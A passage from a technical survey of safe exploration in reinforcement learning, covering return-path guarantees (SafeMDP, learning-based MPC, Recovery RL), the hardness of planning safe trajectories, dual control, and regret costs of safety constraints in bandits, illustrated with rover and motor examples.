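Moldovan and Abbeel's agent has to solve a large optimization problem at every step. SafeMDP, a 2016 algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, avoids this by assuming that the agent knows the transition model and that each action has only one possible outcome. Only the safety of each state is unknown, and the agent estimates it with a Gaussian process. Since repeating a safe move adds no risk, SafeMDP can work with sets of states instead of whole policies.

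A new state must meet three conditions before the agent may visit it:

- **Safe:** measurements in the certified safe set, together with the Lipschitz constant, show that the state satisfies the constraint.
- **Reachable:** an action leads there from the certified safe set.
- **Returnable:** a path leads from there back to the certified safe set, and the agent can show that every state on the path is safe.

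The algorithm finds the returnable states by working backwards from the certified safe set. It adds every safe state from which one action leads into the set, then repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add.

Suppose the rover's home has height 3 and lies on a ring of squares whose other heights are, in order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rover can drop from home to the square of height 1, climb one level at a time, and finally drop from height 5 back to home. It can't reverse either drop. If it can certify only the first three squares as safe, none of them is returnable and it must stay at home. If it can certify all five, the lowest square meets all three conditions. The rover can then add the others one at a time, because each expansion adds only states that are one action away.

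Written as an operation on a certified safe set $S$, one expansion is

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S) \,\cap\, R^{\text{reach}}(S) \,\cap\, \bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S),\, S\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy with which the agent can measure safety. As with SafeOpt, repeating the expansion from the safe seed $S_0$ gives the largest set that any algorithm with the same information can certify, here written $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The seed must itself allow travel from any of its states to any other, but it can be as small as a single state where the agent can stay.

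Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies everything in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. (Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, so a small value is strict.) It also certifies nothing that an agent with perfect measurements could not. The number of measurements $t$ it needs is at most the smallest one for which

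$$\frac{t}{\beta_t\gamma_t} \ge \frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the width of the confidence intervals, $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can reveal, $C$ is a constant that depends on the noise, and $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of states that a learner with perfect measurements could certify. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the right side, and so does dividing every square of the map into four. The bound counts measurements only, and the rover may have to drive a long way between them.

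In the rover experiment, each square was one metre wide. Attempting a slope of more than 30 degrees could damage the rover, so the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. In 525 iterations, it explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area without attempting a forbidden slope or entering the crater. A version that chose measurements without regard to whether they might enlarge the safe set also stayed safe, but it explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

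The theorem did not cover this run because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than it requires. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to the terrain to get both safety and useful exploration. Like Moldovan and Abbeel, they aimed for safety at each iteration rather than a joint guarantee over the whole run.

### Returning with an uncertain model

SafeMDP assumes that the result of every action is known, so it can find a way back by searching a map. An agent controlling a car on a wet road or a robot with an unfamiliar load doesn't know exactly how the machine will respond. It can only predict the way back, and the prediction becomes less certain with every step. If each step adds an error of up to 1 cm and enlarges earlier errors by 20 percent, the total can reach 7 cm after five steps and 187 cm after twenty.

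*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) builds this growing uncertainty into the plan. In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The paper's controller starts with a rough model of the system and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's error. It also needs a safe region and a backup controller that will satisfy the constraints forever once the system is in that region. For a car on a motorway, the constraint could be to stay in the lane, and the backup controller could hold the car near the centre.

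At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It predicts a region that will contain the car after each planned action, with high probability.
2. It looks for a sequence of actions for which every predicted region satisfies the constraints and the last one lies entirely inside the safe region.
3. It carries out the first action, adds the result to its data and plans again.

If the controller can't find a new plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one, which still ends in the safe region, where the backup controller takes over. So the car always has a safe action available, even if it never uses the return path.

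A plan that must end in the safe region may work poorly for the task, so the controller also plans a second path toward the goal with less regard for safety. Both paths start with the same action, which must help with the task and still allow a return to the safe region. In experiments with a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, Koller and colleagues found that the return path mattered for avoiding crashes and the second path for solving the task.

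The guarantee holds for as long as the system operates. It depends on accurate confidence intervals and on the backup controller, which somebody has to provide. The first version of the method, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), required the backup controller to keep the system inside the safe region permanently. The later version lets the system leave the region, as long as it never violates the constraints. In both versions, the backup controller also lets the agent collect its first data while its model is still poor.

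### Exploring everything without going home each time

A controller that always has a way back is safe, but it may never explore all the places it could. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, prove that an agent in a continuous world can stay safe and still explore all of them. They assume the agent knows how it moves but not where the obstacles are. At each stage, it looks for a point that it can reach safely, that would yield enough information, and from which it can return to the safe set, all within a time limit $T$.

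The number of measurements has a limit similar to SafeMDP's, but this limit does not depend on the number of states, so a finer map does not increase it. One reason is that the agent can measure at any point where its uncertainty is at least $\varepsilon$, not only where it is greatest. If traveling between any two points in the safe set takes at most $T_c$, each measurement takes at most $T + T_c$, so the whole exploration ends within a known time.

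The proof excludes some systems in which no safe agent could explore fully. One example is a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its path. To learn where the obstacle is, the pendulum has to approach it, but it can't turn back once it detects the obstacle. Prajapat and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can steer right up to the edge of the region it has certified as safe. They show that this holds for systems that can make any small correction to their path, as cars, wheeled robots and drones commonly can.

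Going home after every measurement would waste time. SageMPC, a practical algorithm, plans the next measurement from wherever the agent is and only checks that a return path still exists. The agent goes back only if it can't find an informative point that leaves enough time to return, which rarely happened in the simulations. In 40 runs with a simulated wheeled robot in ten environments, SageMPC and a version that went home each time both explored all they safely could, but SageMPC finished sooner. Knowing the Lipschitz constant made it even faster, because the robot could certify more ground as safe from each measurement and skip measurements that would not enlarge the safe set.

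### When moves are random

Returning is easier to plan when the agent knows the probabilities of its moves, but chance still complicates it. If the rover can skid, it must be able to get back from everywhere it might end up. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP's conditions to an agent that knows these probabilities but not which states are safe.

The check for returnability starts with the certified safe set. It adds each safe state in which some action has a chance of leading into the set and no chance of leading to an unsafe state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result may include states where that action could instead take the agent to a safe state with no way back. The algorithm removes these by repeating the whole check on only the states that remain, until no more drop out.

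From any remaining state, the agent can return with probability 1, though it may need many attempts. Repeated attempts help against skidding because each one is a new draw from the same known probabilities. If the rover's only uncertainty is about a fact that stays the same, such as whether it can climb the slope, trying again doesn't help, and return is not guaranteed.

The agent must check the way to a new state as well as the way back. Before it sets out, every place the move might take it must be safe, and the agent must be able to get back from there to states it knows are safe. In 80 simulated runs on eight maps, a ground robot moved in its intended direction with a probability of only 35 percent and otherwise veered to one side or the other. With both checks, it reached its goal every time without violating the safety constraint. An earlier method that ignored the randomness reached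 the goal in 35 percent of runs and violated the constraint in the other 65 percent.

### Learning to recover

A robot that sees through a camera may have no map or usable model of its own motion. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for such a robot to learn both which situations are dangerous and how to get out of them. The researchers consider it often impractical or inefficient to return all the way to the starting point, so their robot only has to get back to a nearby state where the risk is low.

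The robot has a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which tries to reduce the risk. A third component, the safety critic, estimates the risk of an action:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The robot still trains the task policy as if it had carried out the proposed action. Otherwise the task policy would never connect its unsafe proposals with their results, and might keep making them.

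Before the robot starts, the critic learns from recorded examples of violations, which people can produce under controlled conditions. In six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher with Recovery RL than with the next best of five earlier methods. On a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images, the ratio was 3 times higher. The robots still violated the constraint at times, so the method reduces accidents during learning but doesn't rule them out.

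The recovery policy protects the robot only if the critic is accurate and the recovery policy lowers the risk. Even with a perfect critic, recovery can start too late, because $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives less weight to distant accidents. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.1, an accident that is certain to happen in 22 steps has an estimated risk of $0.9^{22}$, or 0.098, and does not trigger a recovery. If the accident becomes unavoidable before the estimate reaches the threshold, the recovery policy takes over too late. Setting $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 1 would remove this problem, because the critic would then estimate the probability of any future violation.

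A robot that can return to a safe place can also learn with less human help. Robots usually learn a task over many attempts, and somebody has to put everything back in place after a failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a carton of milk and can't continue until a person has wiped it up. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that changes the robot's actions as little as possible while keeping it out of unsafe states and bringing it back to a target region by a set time. The robot can then begin its next attempt without help. Shinde and colleagues note that such filters depend on a fairly accurate simulator, so this one suits a robot whose motion engineers already understand well.

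### When is it enough to stay safe?

If a constraint must hold at every step, the agent can visit only states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever. A return path is one way to ensure this, because it leads to a place where the agent already knows how to stay safe. The agent doesn't need the path if it can stay safe where it is.

A car among fixed obstacles can usually stay safe by stopping. In SageMPC's simulations with a car, a plan could therefore end at any position the algorithm had certified as safe, provided the car was stationary there. The return path could be as short as the braking distance, so the controller had to plan only 25 steps ahead, compared with 80 for the wheeled robot that had to get back to its starting point. The car explored three difficult environments without hitting anything, although Prajapat and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals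 than the theorem requires.

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so to stay safe it would need a clear loop to circle in and enough fuel. For some systems, an expert can describe the safe states directly. In their workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter. Experienced pilots could specify the ranges of position, speed and tilt from which it would land safely if its controls shut down. The helicopter could then explore anywhere within these ranges without planning a route home. Moldovan and Abbeel recommend this approach only where the safe states are simple enough for an expert to list.

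Staying safe is a poor substitute for returning if the agent still has something to do. The rover at the bottom of the pit can satisfy its constraint by standing still, but it can no longer explore. Prajapat and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can travel safely between any two of its stopping places within a limited time. The car satisfies this assumption because it can turn and drive off again after it stops, so stopping keeps it safe without ending its exploration.

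Shinde and colleagues gave up the guarantee of return in continuous spaces because tracking every returnable state would take too much computation. Their algorithm still checks that each state the robot moves to is probably safe, but they acknowledge that the robot can get stuck. In 425 simulated runs, it reached the goal in 70 percent and violated the constraint in 7 percent. In the remaining 23 percent it did neither, because it got stuck or was too cautious to certify a route as safe. When they let the robot accept more risk each time it ran out of places to explore, it reached the goal in 88 percent of runs, but violations rose to 10 percent.

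The agent's own actions can also remove a way back that it has already checked. Shinde and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. Moving a container can block the arm's route back, so they could not guarantee a return here either. The arm reached the other side of the table in 82 percent of 55 trials and tipped a container too far in 4 percent. When it planned for more randomness in the effects of its pushes, it tipped no containers too far but reached the other side in only 76 percent.

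## Why can the best safe trajectory not be worked out in advance?

An agent that can always get back still has to decide where to go. It cannot work out the best safe trajectory in advance, for three reasons. The observations it needs to identify that trajectory lie along the routes it is choosing between. Planning with the best estimate of the transition model can lead it into a trap. And even if it describes its uncertainty correctly, finding a plan that is safe enough can take too much computation.

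### The answer lies along the route

Suppose the rover has to drive from its base to a goal. A long corridor takes 30 steps, and the rover has certified all of it as safe. A short corridor takes 10 steps but crosses a hollow, and the rover believes there is a 20 percent chance that it could not climb out. Two steps into the short corridor is a ledge where the rover can safely turn back, and from which it can see whether the hollow has an exit. It has three plans:

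| Plan | Steps if there is an exit | Steps if there is none | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long corridor | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Take the short corridor without looking | 10 | stuck | none, because it may never arrive |
| Look from the ledge, then decide | 10 | 34 | 14.8 |

At a required safety level of 98 percent, the rover may not enter the hollow without looking first. Its best plan is to drive to the ledge, look for an exit, and then take the short route if it sees one or the long corridor if it doesn't. No single trajectory can be fixed in advance, because whether the rover will drive 10 steps or 34 depends on what it sees from the ledge.

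Looking is worthwhile if the chance of an exit is above one in six. If the rover has to make the journey ten times (not counting the drives back to base), a 2 percent chance is enough, because the rover can use the answer on every later journey.

Now suppose there is no ledge, and the rover can see the exit only from the bottom of the hollow. The rover then has no safe way to check the short corridor, so it will take the long one every time, even if the short one is safe.

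*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies this dependence in worlds where each action has one outcome. The agent's model lists every outcome that each action might have. The agent uses this list to compute the largest zone of states and actions in which no listed outcome would violate the constraint or take the agent out of the zone. It then collects data inside the zone, deletes the outcomes that the data rule out, and computes a new zone. The zone never shrinks, the list never grows, and exploration ends when both stop changing.

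Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out some outcome outside it, which requires a regularity assumption. The final zone may be smaller than the one an agent with a perfect model would find. A designer cannot compute the final zone beforehand because its extent depends on transitions the agent has not yet observed.

### Why the best estimate is not enough

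Planning with the average of all the models the agent considers possible can go wrong, as with the slope in the last section, which the rover either can or cannot climb. Moldovan and Abbeel give another example, with two equally likely models, in which repeating one action forever is safe under the average model but unsafe given the actual uncertainty.

A calculation that uses only the average model cannot avoid this mistake, because different kinds of uncertainty can have the same average. A loose slope where each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success has the same average model as the slope in the last section. The penalty for uncertainty distinguishes them, because it is zero for the loose slope and 0.5 per attempt for the other.

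Replanning doesn't correct this mistake in time. The rover learns from one failed attempt that it cannot climb out, but by then it is already in the hollow.

A designer also can't avoid the difficulty by listing safe actions and letting the agent plan freely with them. In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, one policy takes action $a$ twice and then alternates between $b$ and $a$, and it is safe at a level of 0.8. Another policy also starts with $a$ but then takes $c$ forever, and it is certain to end in a state it cannot leave. Both policies take $a$ in the starting state and pass through state $B$, so whether that action or that state is safe depends on the rest of the policy. In the same way, driving to the ledge is safe only if the rover looks before going further.

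The agent therefore has to judge whole policies. On a map of 100 squares with four actions each, there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, policies that assign one action to each square. In a known MDP, dynamic programming finds the best policy without checking them all, because the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there. In an unknown MDP, the best action also depends on what the agent has learned on the way.

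### Checking the way home is NP-hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists, meaning one that keeps the probability of return at δ or above, is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a formula true. A small example is

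$$(x \text{ or } y \text{ or } z) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or not } y \text{ or } z).$$

The proof turns any such formula into a journey:

1. The agent leaves its home $D$, goes to a state $S$ and waits there until somebody recalls it.
2. The way home leads through one row of three gates for each bracket in the formula. Each gate stands for one term, such as "not $x$", and the agent must choose one gate in each row.
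3. The agent can pass a gate only if its term is true. It does not know the values of the variables and considers every combination equally likely.

If the agent chooses $x$ in the first row and "not $x$" in the second, it cannot get home in any of the possible models. If it chooses $z$ in both rows, it gets home in half of them. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when it can pick one term from each bracket without picking both a variable and its negation, which is also when the formula can be true. A fast test for whether a safe journey exists would therefore be a fast test for 3SAT. With 50 rows there are $3^{50}$, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, combinations of gates, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

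Staying home is always safe, so strictly speaking the construction shows that it is hard to check whether a particular journey is safe. It also covers only whether the agent has any chance of returning, but adding one likely model in which every gate is open extends it to whether that chance reaches a level such as 98 percent. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm avoids this difficulty by using a stricter condition, which rejects some safe plans.

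The difficulty depends on how many models the agent has to consider. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have a finite list of possible MDPs and need one strategy that works in all of them. In one example, a card is missing from a deck of 52. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, but it has only one guess at the missing card, and a wrong guess loses for good. The agent can't work out the right guess in advance, but it can easily find the right strategy, which is to keep looking until it has seen 51 different cards and then name the missing one. This takes about 230 draws on average.

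Deciding whether some strategy succeeds with probability 1 in every model on the list is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be harder than 3SAT. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the number of models is fixed, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the agent can make its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes. However, just 20 unknown yes-or-no facts give about a million models. Earlier work showed that if the required probability may be lower than 1, even an approximate answer is NP-hard to compute with only two models.

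Learning from the data can be as hard as planning. To make full use of its observations, Yang and colleagues' agent would have to rule out every outcome that does not fit any complete transition model consistent with the data and the Lipschitz constant. They show that this is equivalent to the clique problem, another NP-hard problem, which asks whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all linked to each other. Their practical algorithm rules out only the outcomes that fail a simpler test. It remains safe but may keep avoiding places that the data already show to be harmless.

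### Planning what to learn

Control engineers have known a version of this problem since 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum introduced the theory of dual control. A controller of an unfamiliar system has two aims, to control the system well now and to learn how to control it better later. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that an adaptive controller takes only past observations into account, while a dual controller also considers future ones. An adaptive controller would send the rover down the long corridor every time, because driving to the ledge brings no benefit except information. A dual controller would take into account that this information saves 15.2 steps on the first journey alone.

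In principle, dynamic programming gives the exact solution. The agent treats its belief $b$ about the transition model as part of the state, and the value of being in state $s$ with belief $b$ is

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s',b')\big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen the next state $s'$. An action that teaches the agent something useful leads to a belief with a higher value, so no separate exploration bonus is necessary. With a safety constraint, the maximum covers only safe plans.

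Planning in advance is difficult because the agent could reach so many different beliefs. If there are four actions and five possible observations at each step, ten steps can produce $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, different histories, and each may leave the agent with a different belief. Feldbaum wrote in 1963 that the most important task for the immediate future was to develop approximate methods (quoted in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Researchers have since developed many, including the one in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019).

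Even simple cases without a safety constraint are difficult. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) consider a system with output $y = u'\theta + e$, where $u$ is the input, $\theta$ is a list of unknown numbers and $e$ is random noise. The controller learns nothing about $\theta$ from an input of 0. If $\theta$ is a single number, and both the noise and the controller's uncertainty about $\theta$ have a variance of 1, an input of 1 halves the variance of the controller's estimate and an input of 3 reduces it to a tenth. The largest inputs are therefore the most informative, but in a physical system they are often also the most dangerous.

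Earlier researchers had worked out an exact theory for bounded inputs and costs. To extend it to unbounded ones, Wang and colleagues replace the noise with a simpler random variable that has the same mean and variance. They prove that the simplified system has an optimal policy and that standard algorithms converge to its optimal cost. They do not establish how close that policy is to the best one for the original system.

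### Plan, act and plan again

Most safe exploration algorithms make a plan that is safe given current knowledge, carry out part of it, and plan again with the new data, instead of trying to solve the dual control problem. The agent in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) is never reset. It knows its constraints but not exactly where its actions will take it, so it can't reliably plan to visit an informative place.

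The paper's algorithm, SageDynX, searches for a policy that is safe under every plausible model and leads to an informative state under at least one of them. If the agent ends up near where that model predicted, it collects the intended data, and if it ends up far away, it learns that the model is wrong. If errors grow as in the last section's example, a model accurate to 1 cm at each step, noise included, is off by at most about 7 cm after five steps. An agent 20 cm from the predicted position can therefore conclude that the model was off by more than 1 cm on at least one step. Whether or not the prediction held, the agent then replans from where it is while keeping a return path open.

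### The best trajectory the agent could have found

An agent can't discover a safe route by replanning if every way of checking that route is unsafe. In the example without a ledge, the best safe trajectory in hindsight may take 10 steps, while every safe agent takes 30. Compared with that trajectory, a safe agent takes 20 extra steps on every journey, so its regret grows forever, however well it learns.

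Researchers therefore compare the agent with the best trajectory or policy that it could have discovered safely. Turchetta and colleagues (2019) measure regret against the best option in the largest set that the agent could certify from its safe seed. Prajapat and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy connected to the safe seed, meaning one that the agent could reach by gradually changing a policy it already knows to be safe, without passing through an unsafe one. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm SageDynX stays safe and finds a policy close to the best connected one within a limited time. The comparison covers only a fixed number of steps ahead and only policies that keep a small margin from the constraints.

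"Near-optimal" in such a theorem can therefore describe an agent that performs much worse than the best safe policy. The gap depends on the safe seed and on what the agent can do. SafeOpt cannot reach a safe region that is separated from its seed by unsafe options. *GoSafe* (2021) presents an extension that can reach such regions in systems where a bad policy takes time to do damage. The agent learns which states a backup controller can recover from. It can then try a policy from outside the certified region and switch to the backup if the trial starts to go wrong. Under certain conditions, it finds the best safe policy overall.

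### How much of the safe region does the agent need to explore?

SafeMDP eventually explores everything it can certify as safe, which is wasteful if the agent has only one goal. If a third corridor in the rover's world would take at least 35 steps, the rover never needs to find out whether that corridor is safe, because it already has a safe route of 30 steps.

GoOSE, the algorithm in the 2019 paper by Turchetta and colleagues, explores only where the task requires it:

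1. An ordinary algorithm with no safety rule of its own proposes an option from the optimistic set, which contains everything the agent might still be able to certify.
2. If the agent has already certified the option, it takes it.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified options by how much they would help the agent to reach the proposed one. It selects the highest-ranking options that a safe measurement might certify.
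4. The agent takes the most uncertain of the safe measurements that could do this, and updates both sets. It repeats the last two steps until it has either certified the proposal or ruled it out.

When the task is to find a short path, GoOSE ranks states by the estimated length of a route through each one, optimistically assuming that the unknown part is passable. In the worst case, it needs as many measurements as full exploration. Apart from these measurements, the ordinary algorithm performs as well as if it had been given the set of safe options from the start.

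Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on 64 journeys across real Martian terrain data from 16 locations. They compared it with SafeMDP and with SEO, an earlier algorithm that aims for a cheap route but does not guarantee that it will find a path where one exists. The figures are percentages of SafeMDP's results:

| Algorithm | Measurements before finding a path | Cost of the exploration route | Computing time per iteration |
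|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0 | 12.7 | 37.8 |
| SEO | 38.4 | 0.7 | 518 |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but SEO needed much less travel. Which is better depends on whether measuring or driving uses more resources. GoOSE also assumes that each action has a single known outcome. When Shinde and colleagues made the robot's moves random, the earlier method that failed in most runs was a version of GoOSE.

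When the transitions are unknown, the agent can also direct its learning towards the task, as ASE does in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. SageDynX compares the highest reward that any plausible model would allow with the reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, its total deviation from the ideal path was about a tenth of that of a version that explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps before turning to the task.

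An agent may not need to identify every dangerous action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, start from a nominal policy, which would control the system if safety did not matter. In each state, a controller takes the permitted action closest to the nominal one. Suppose a rover approaching a bend can drive at any speed from 0 to 10, the nominal policy proposes 6, and any speed above 4 ends in a crash. The best safe choice is 4, which is 2 away from the proposal. The controller must therefore forbid speeds above 4 and up to 8, because they are at least as close to the proposal. Speeds above 8 would also cause a crash, but they can stay permitted because the controller would never choose them while 4 is available.

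The dangerous actions that the controller must forbid form the critical set. In symbols, if $Q_V$ is the set of state-action pairs after which the agent can still avoid failure forever, and $a^*(s)$ is the best safe action in state $s$, the critical set is

$$Q_{\text{crit}} = \{(s,a) \notin Q_V : |a-\pi(s)| \le |a^*(s)-\pi(s)|\},$$

where $\pi$ is the nominal policy and $s$ is any state from which failure is still avoidable. Massiani and colleagues prove that a list of permitted actions that includes the best safe ones leads to the best safe policy if and only if it excludes the critical set. The list may also leave out any number of other safe actions.

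They tested this on a simulated hovering craft with a simple nominal policy. After 196 samples, the learned list lacked 43 percent of the safe state-action pairs, but the controller's actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2 percent of the available range. With a nominal policy that chose actions at random, every dangerous action was critical, and the agent had to learn nearly the whole boundary.

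This reduces what the agent has to know, but it does not make the learning safe. The craft failed four times in 20 training episodes because the agent learned about the critical set partly by entering it. A safe explorer would have to rule out the same actions using data collected outside the set and a regularity assumption. The critical set also depends on the nominal policy, so it changes if the agent is still improving that policy, and a dangerous action that was previously irrelevant may become one the controller would choose.

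## How much data and reward does safety cost?

A cautious agent loses reward while it keeps to actions it can certify as safe, and it needs extra data before it can certify better ones. The minimum reward lost and extra data needed depend mostly on whether the safety constraint applies at every step of learning, to an average over many steps or episodes, or only to the policy the agent returns at the end. Regret in this section compares the agent with the best action or policy that satisfies the constraint, so it excludes reward the agent could have earned only by being unsafe.

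### A limit in every round

The simplest results are for bandits, which are tasks without states. In each round of a linear bandit, the agent chooses an action described by $d$ numbers. The action's reward and cost are weighted sums of these numbers. The agent doesn't know the weights and observes both sums with random noise.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, require the cost to stay at or below a limit $\tau$ in every round, with high probability over the whole run. The agent's safe seed is a single action with a known cost $c_0$ and reward $r_0$. For any algorithm, they prove, there is a task in which the regret over $T$ rounds is at least of order

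$$\max\left(d\sqrt{T},\; \frac{1-r_0}{(\tau-c_0)^2}\right).$$

The term $d\sqrt{T}$ applies even without a constraint, and the safety constraint adds the other term. Rewards are at most 1, so $1-r_0$ is the most the agent can lose per round by repeating the safe action. The difference $\tau-c_0$ is the safety gap, which is small if the safe action is close to the limit.

A motor that can run at any speed $x$ from 0 to 1 shows why the gap is squared. The reward is $x$ and the vibration is $fx$, where the agent knows only that $f$ is either 0 or 1. Vibration must not exceed 0.1, and the safe action is to leave the motor off. Until the agent rules out $f=1$, it may not run the motor faster than 0.1. At that speed the vibration is either 0 or 0.1. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 1,100 measurements to tell these apart with a 5 percent chance of error.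 If $f$ is 0, full speed was safe all along, and the agent lost 0.9 in reward on each measurement.

With a limit of 0.01, the difference in vibration is ten times smaller, so the agent needs 100 times as many measurements, or about 110,000. An agent that could ignore the limit would run the motor at full speed and know the answer after about 11 rounds.

For a fixed safety gap, the regret added by the safety constraint doesn't grow with $T$, so $d\sqrt{T}$ eventually exceeds it. This added regret matters most when the gap is small compared with the length of the run. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a gap with $1/(\tau-c_0) = \sqrt{d}\,T^{3/8}$ and a safe action with a reward of at most 1/2. The regret is then at least of order $d\,T^{3/4}$, compared with $d\,T^{1/2}$ for an agent without a constraint. For $d=2$ and 100 million rounds, this gap is about 0.0007, and the regret rises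 from about 20,000 to about 2 million, ignoring constants. If the gap is as small as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the regret grows in proportion to $T$, so in the worst case the agent never learns to do well.

Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, combines pessimism about cost with optimism about reward. It certifies every action whose highest plausible cost is within the limit, then takes the certified action with the highest plausible reward. The best safe action may not be certified yet, but the agent can go part of the way towards it from the safe seed, as the motor can run at a low speed. If the agent is uncertain about the best action's cost by $u$, it can certify at least a fraction

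$$\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2u}$$

of the way. For $u=0.1$, that is a third of the way with a gap of 0.1, but only 5 percent with a gap of 0.01.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of LC-LUCB is at most of order

$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\right)d\sqrt{T}.$$

With $r_0=0.5$, the constraint multiplies the usual bound by 6 for a gap of 0.1 and by 51 for a gap of 0.01. This factor does not shrink in longer runs, whereas under the lower bound the effect of the constraint could become negligible. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared gap in the lower bound is the best possible. In their simulations with ten-dimensional actions, learning became harder as they lowered the limit from 0.8 to 0.2.

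The algorithm can't work if the actions are unrelated, because the agent can't move gradually from a safe action to an unknown one. Giving patients a drug known to be safe reveals nothing about a different drug, so the agent can never certify the second one. The problem becomes solvable if the limit applies only to the expected cost of a random choice in each round. Suppose the safe drug has a cost of 0.1, the limit is 0.2, and no drug has a cost above 1. The agent may then give the unknown drug with probability 1/9, because $\frac{8}{9}\times 0.1 + \frac{1}{9}\times 1 = 0.2$. But on average, one patient in nine then receives a drug whose cost may be far above the limit.

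### Does regret have to grow faster?

An earlier analysis, *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), suggested that a constraint in every round might make regret grow faster even with a comfortable safety gap. The regret of its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, depends on where the best safe action lies. If that action satisfies the constraint with a margin the agent knows, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, as it would without a constraint. If the action lies exactly at the limit, the bound on regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The best action often lies at the limit, as it does for the motor if $f$ is 1, because more speed brings more reward until the vibration becomes too strong.

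The exponent 2/3 comes from the algorithm's two phases. For the first $T'$ rounds, Safe-LUCB takes random actions from a small set that is certain to be safe. After that it pursues reward within the certified safe set. Its uncertainty is then about $1/\sqrt{T'}$, so it has to stay about that far short of the limit. The total loss is roughly

$$T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}},$$

which is smallest when $T'$ is about $T^{2/3}$. In a run of a million rounds, the agent explores at random for about 10,000 rounds and then loses about 0.01 in each later round, which adds up to another 10,000.

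LC-LUCB keeps learning about the constraint while it pursues reward, without a separate exploration phase. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ even if the best action lies at the limit. Amani and colleagues study a different setting, in which the same unknown weights determine both the reward and the constraint, and the agent never observes the cost directly. The better rate carries over to that setting only in special cases.

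Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, also reduce the regret rate from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. Their constraint is linear and an adversary may change the losses from round to round, but the agent sees the losses of all actions after each round. So for linear constraints, safety in every round need not make regret grow faster, though it can make regret many times larger if the agent has little room to experiment.

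### When safe actions reveal nothing

Suppose the motor must not vibrate at all. The only action certain to be safe is leaving it off. But a motor that is off doesn't vibrate, whatever the value of $f$, so the agent learns nothing about $f$ no matter how many measurements it takes.

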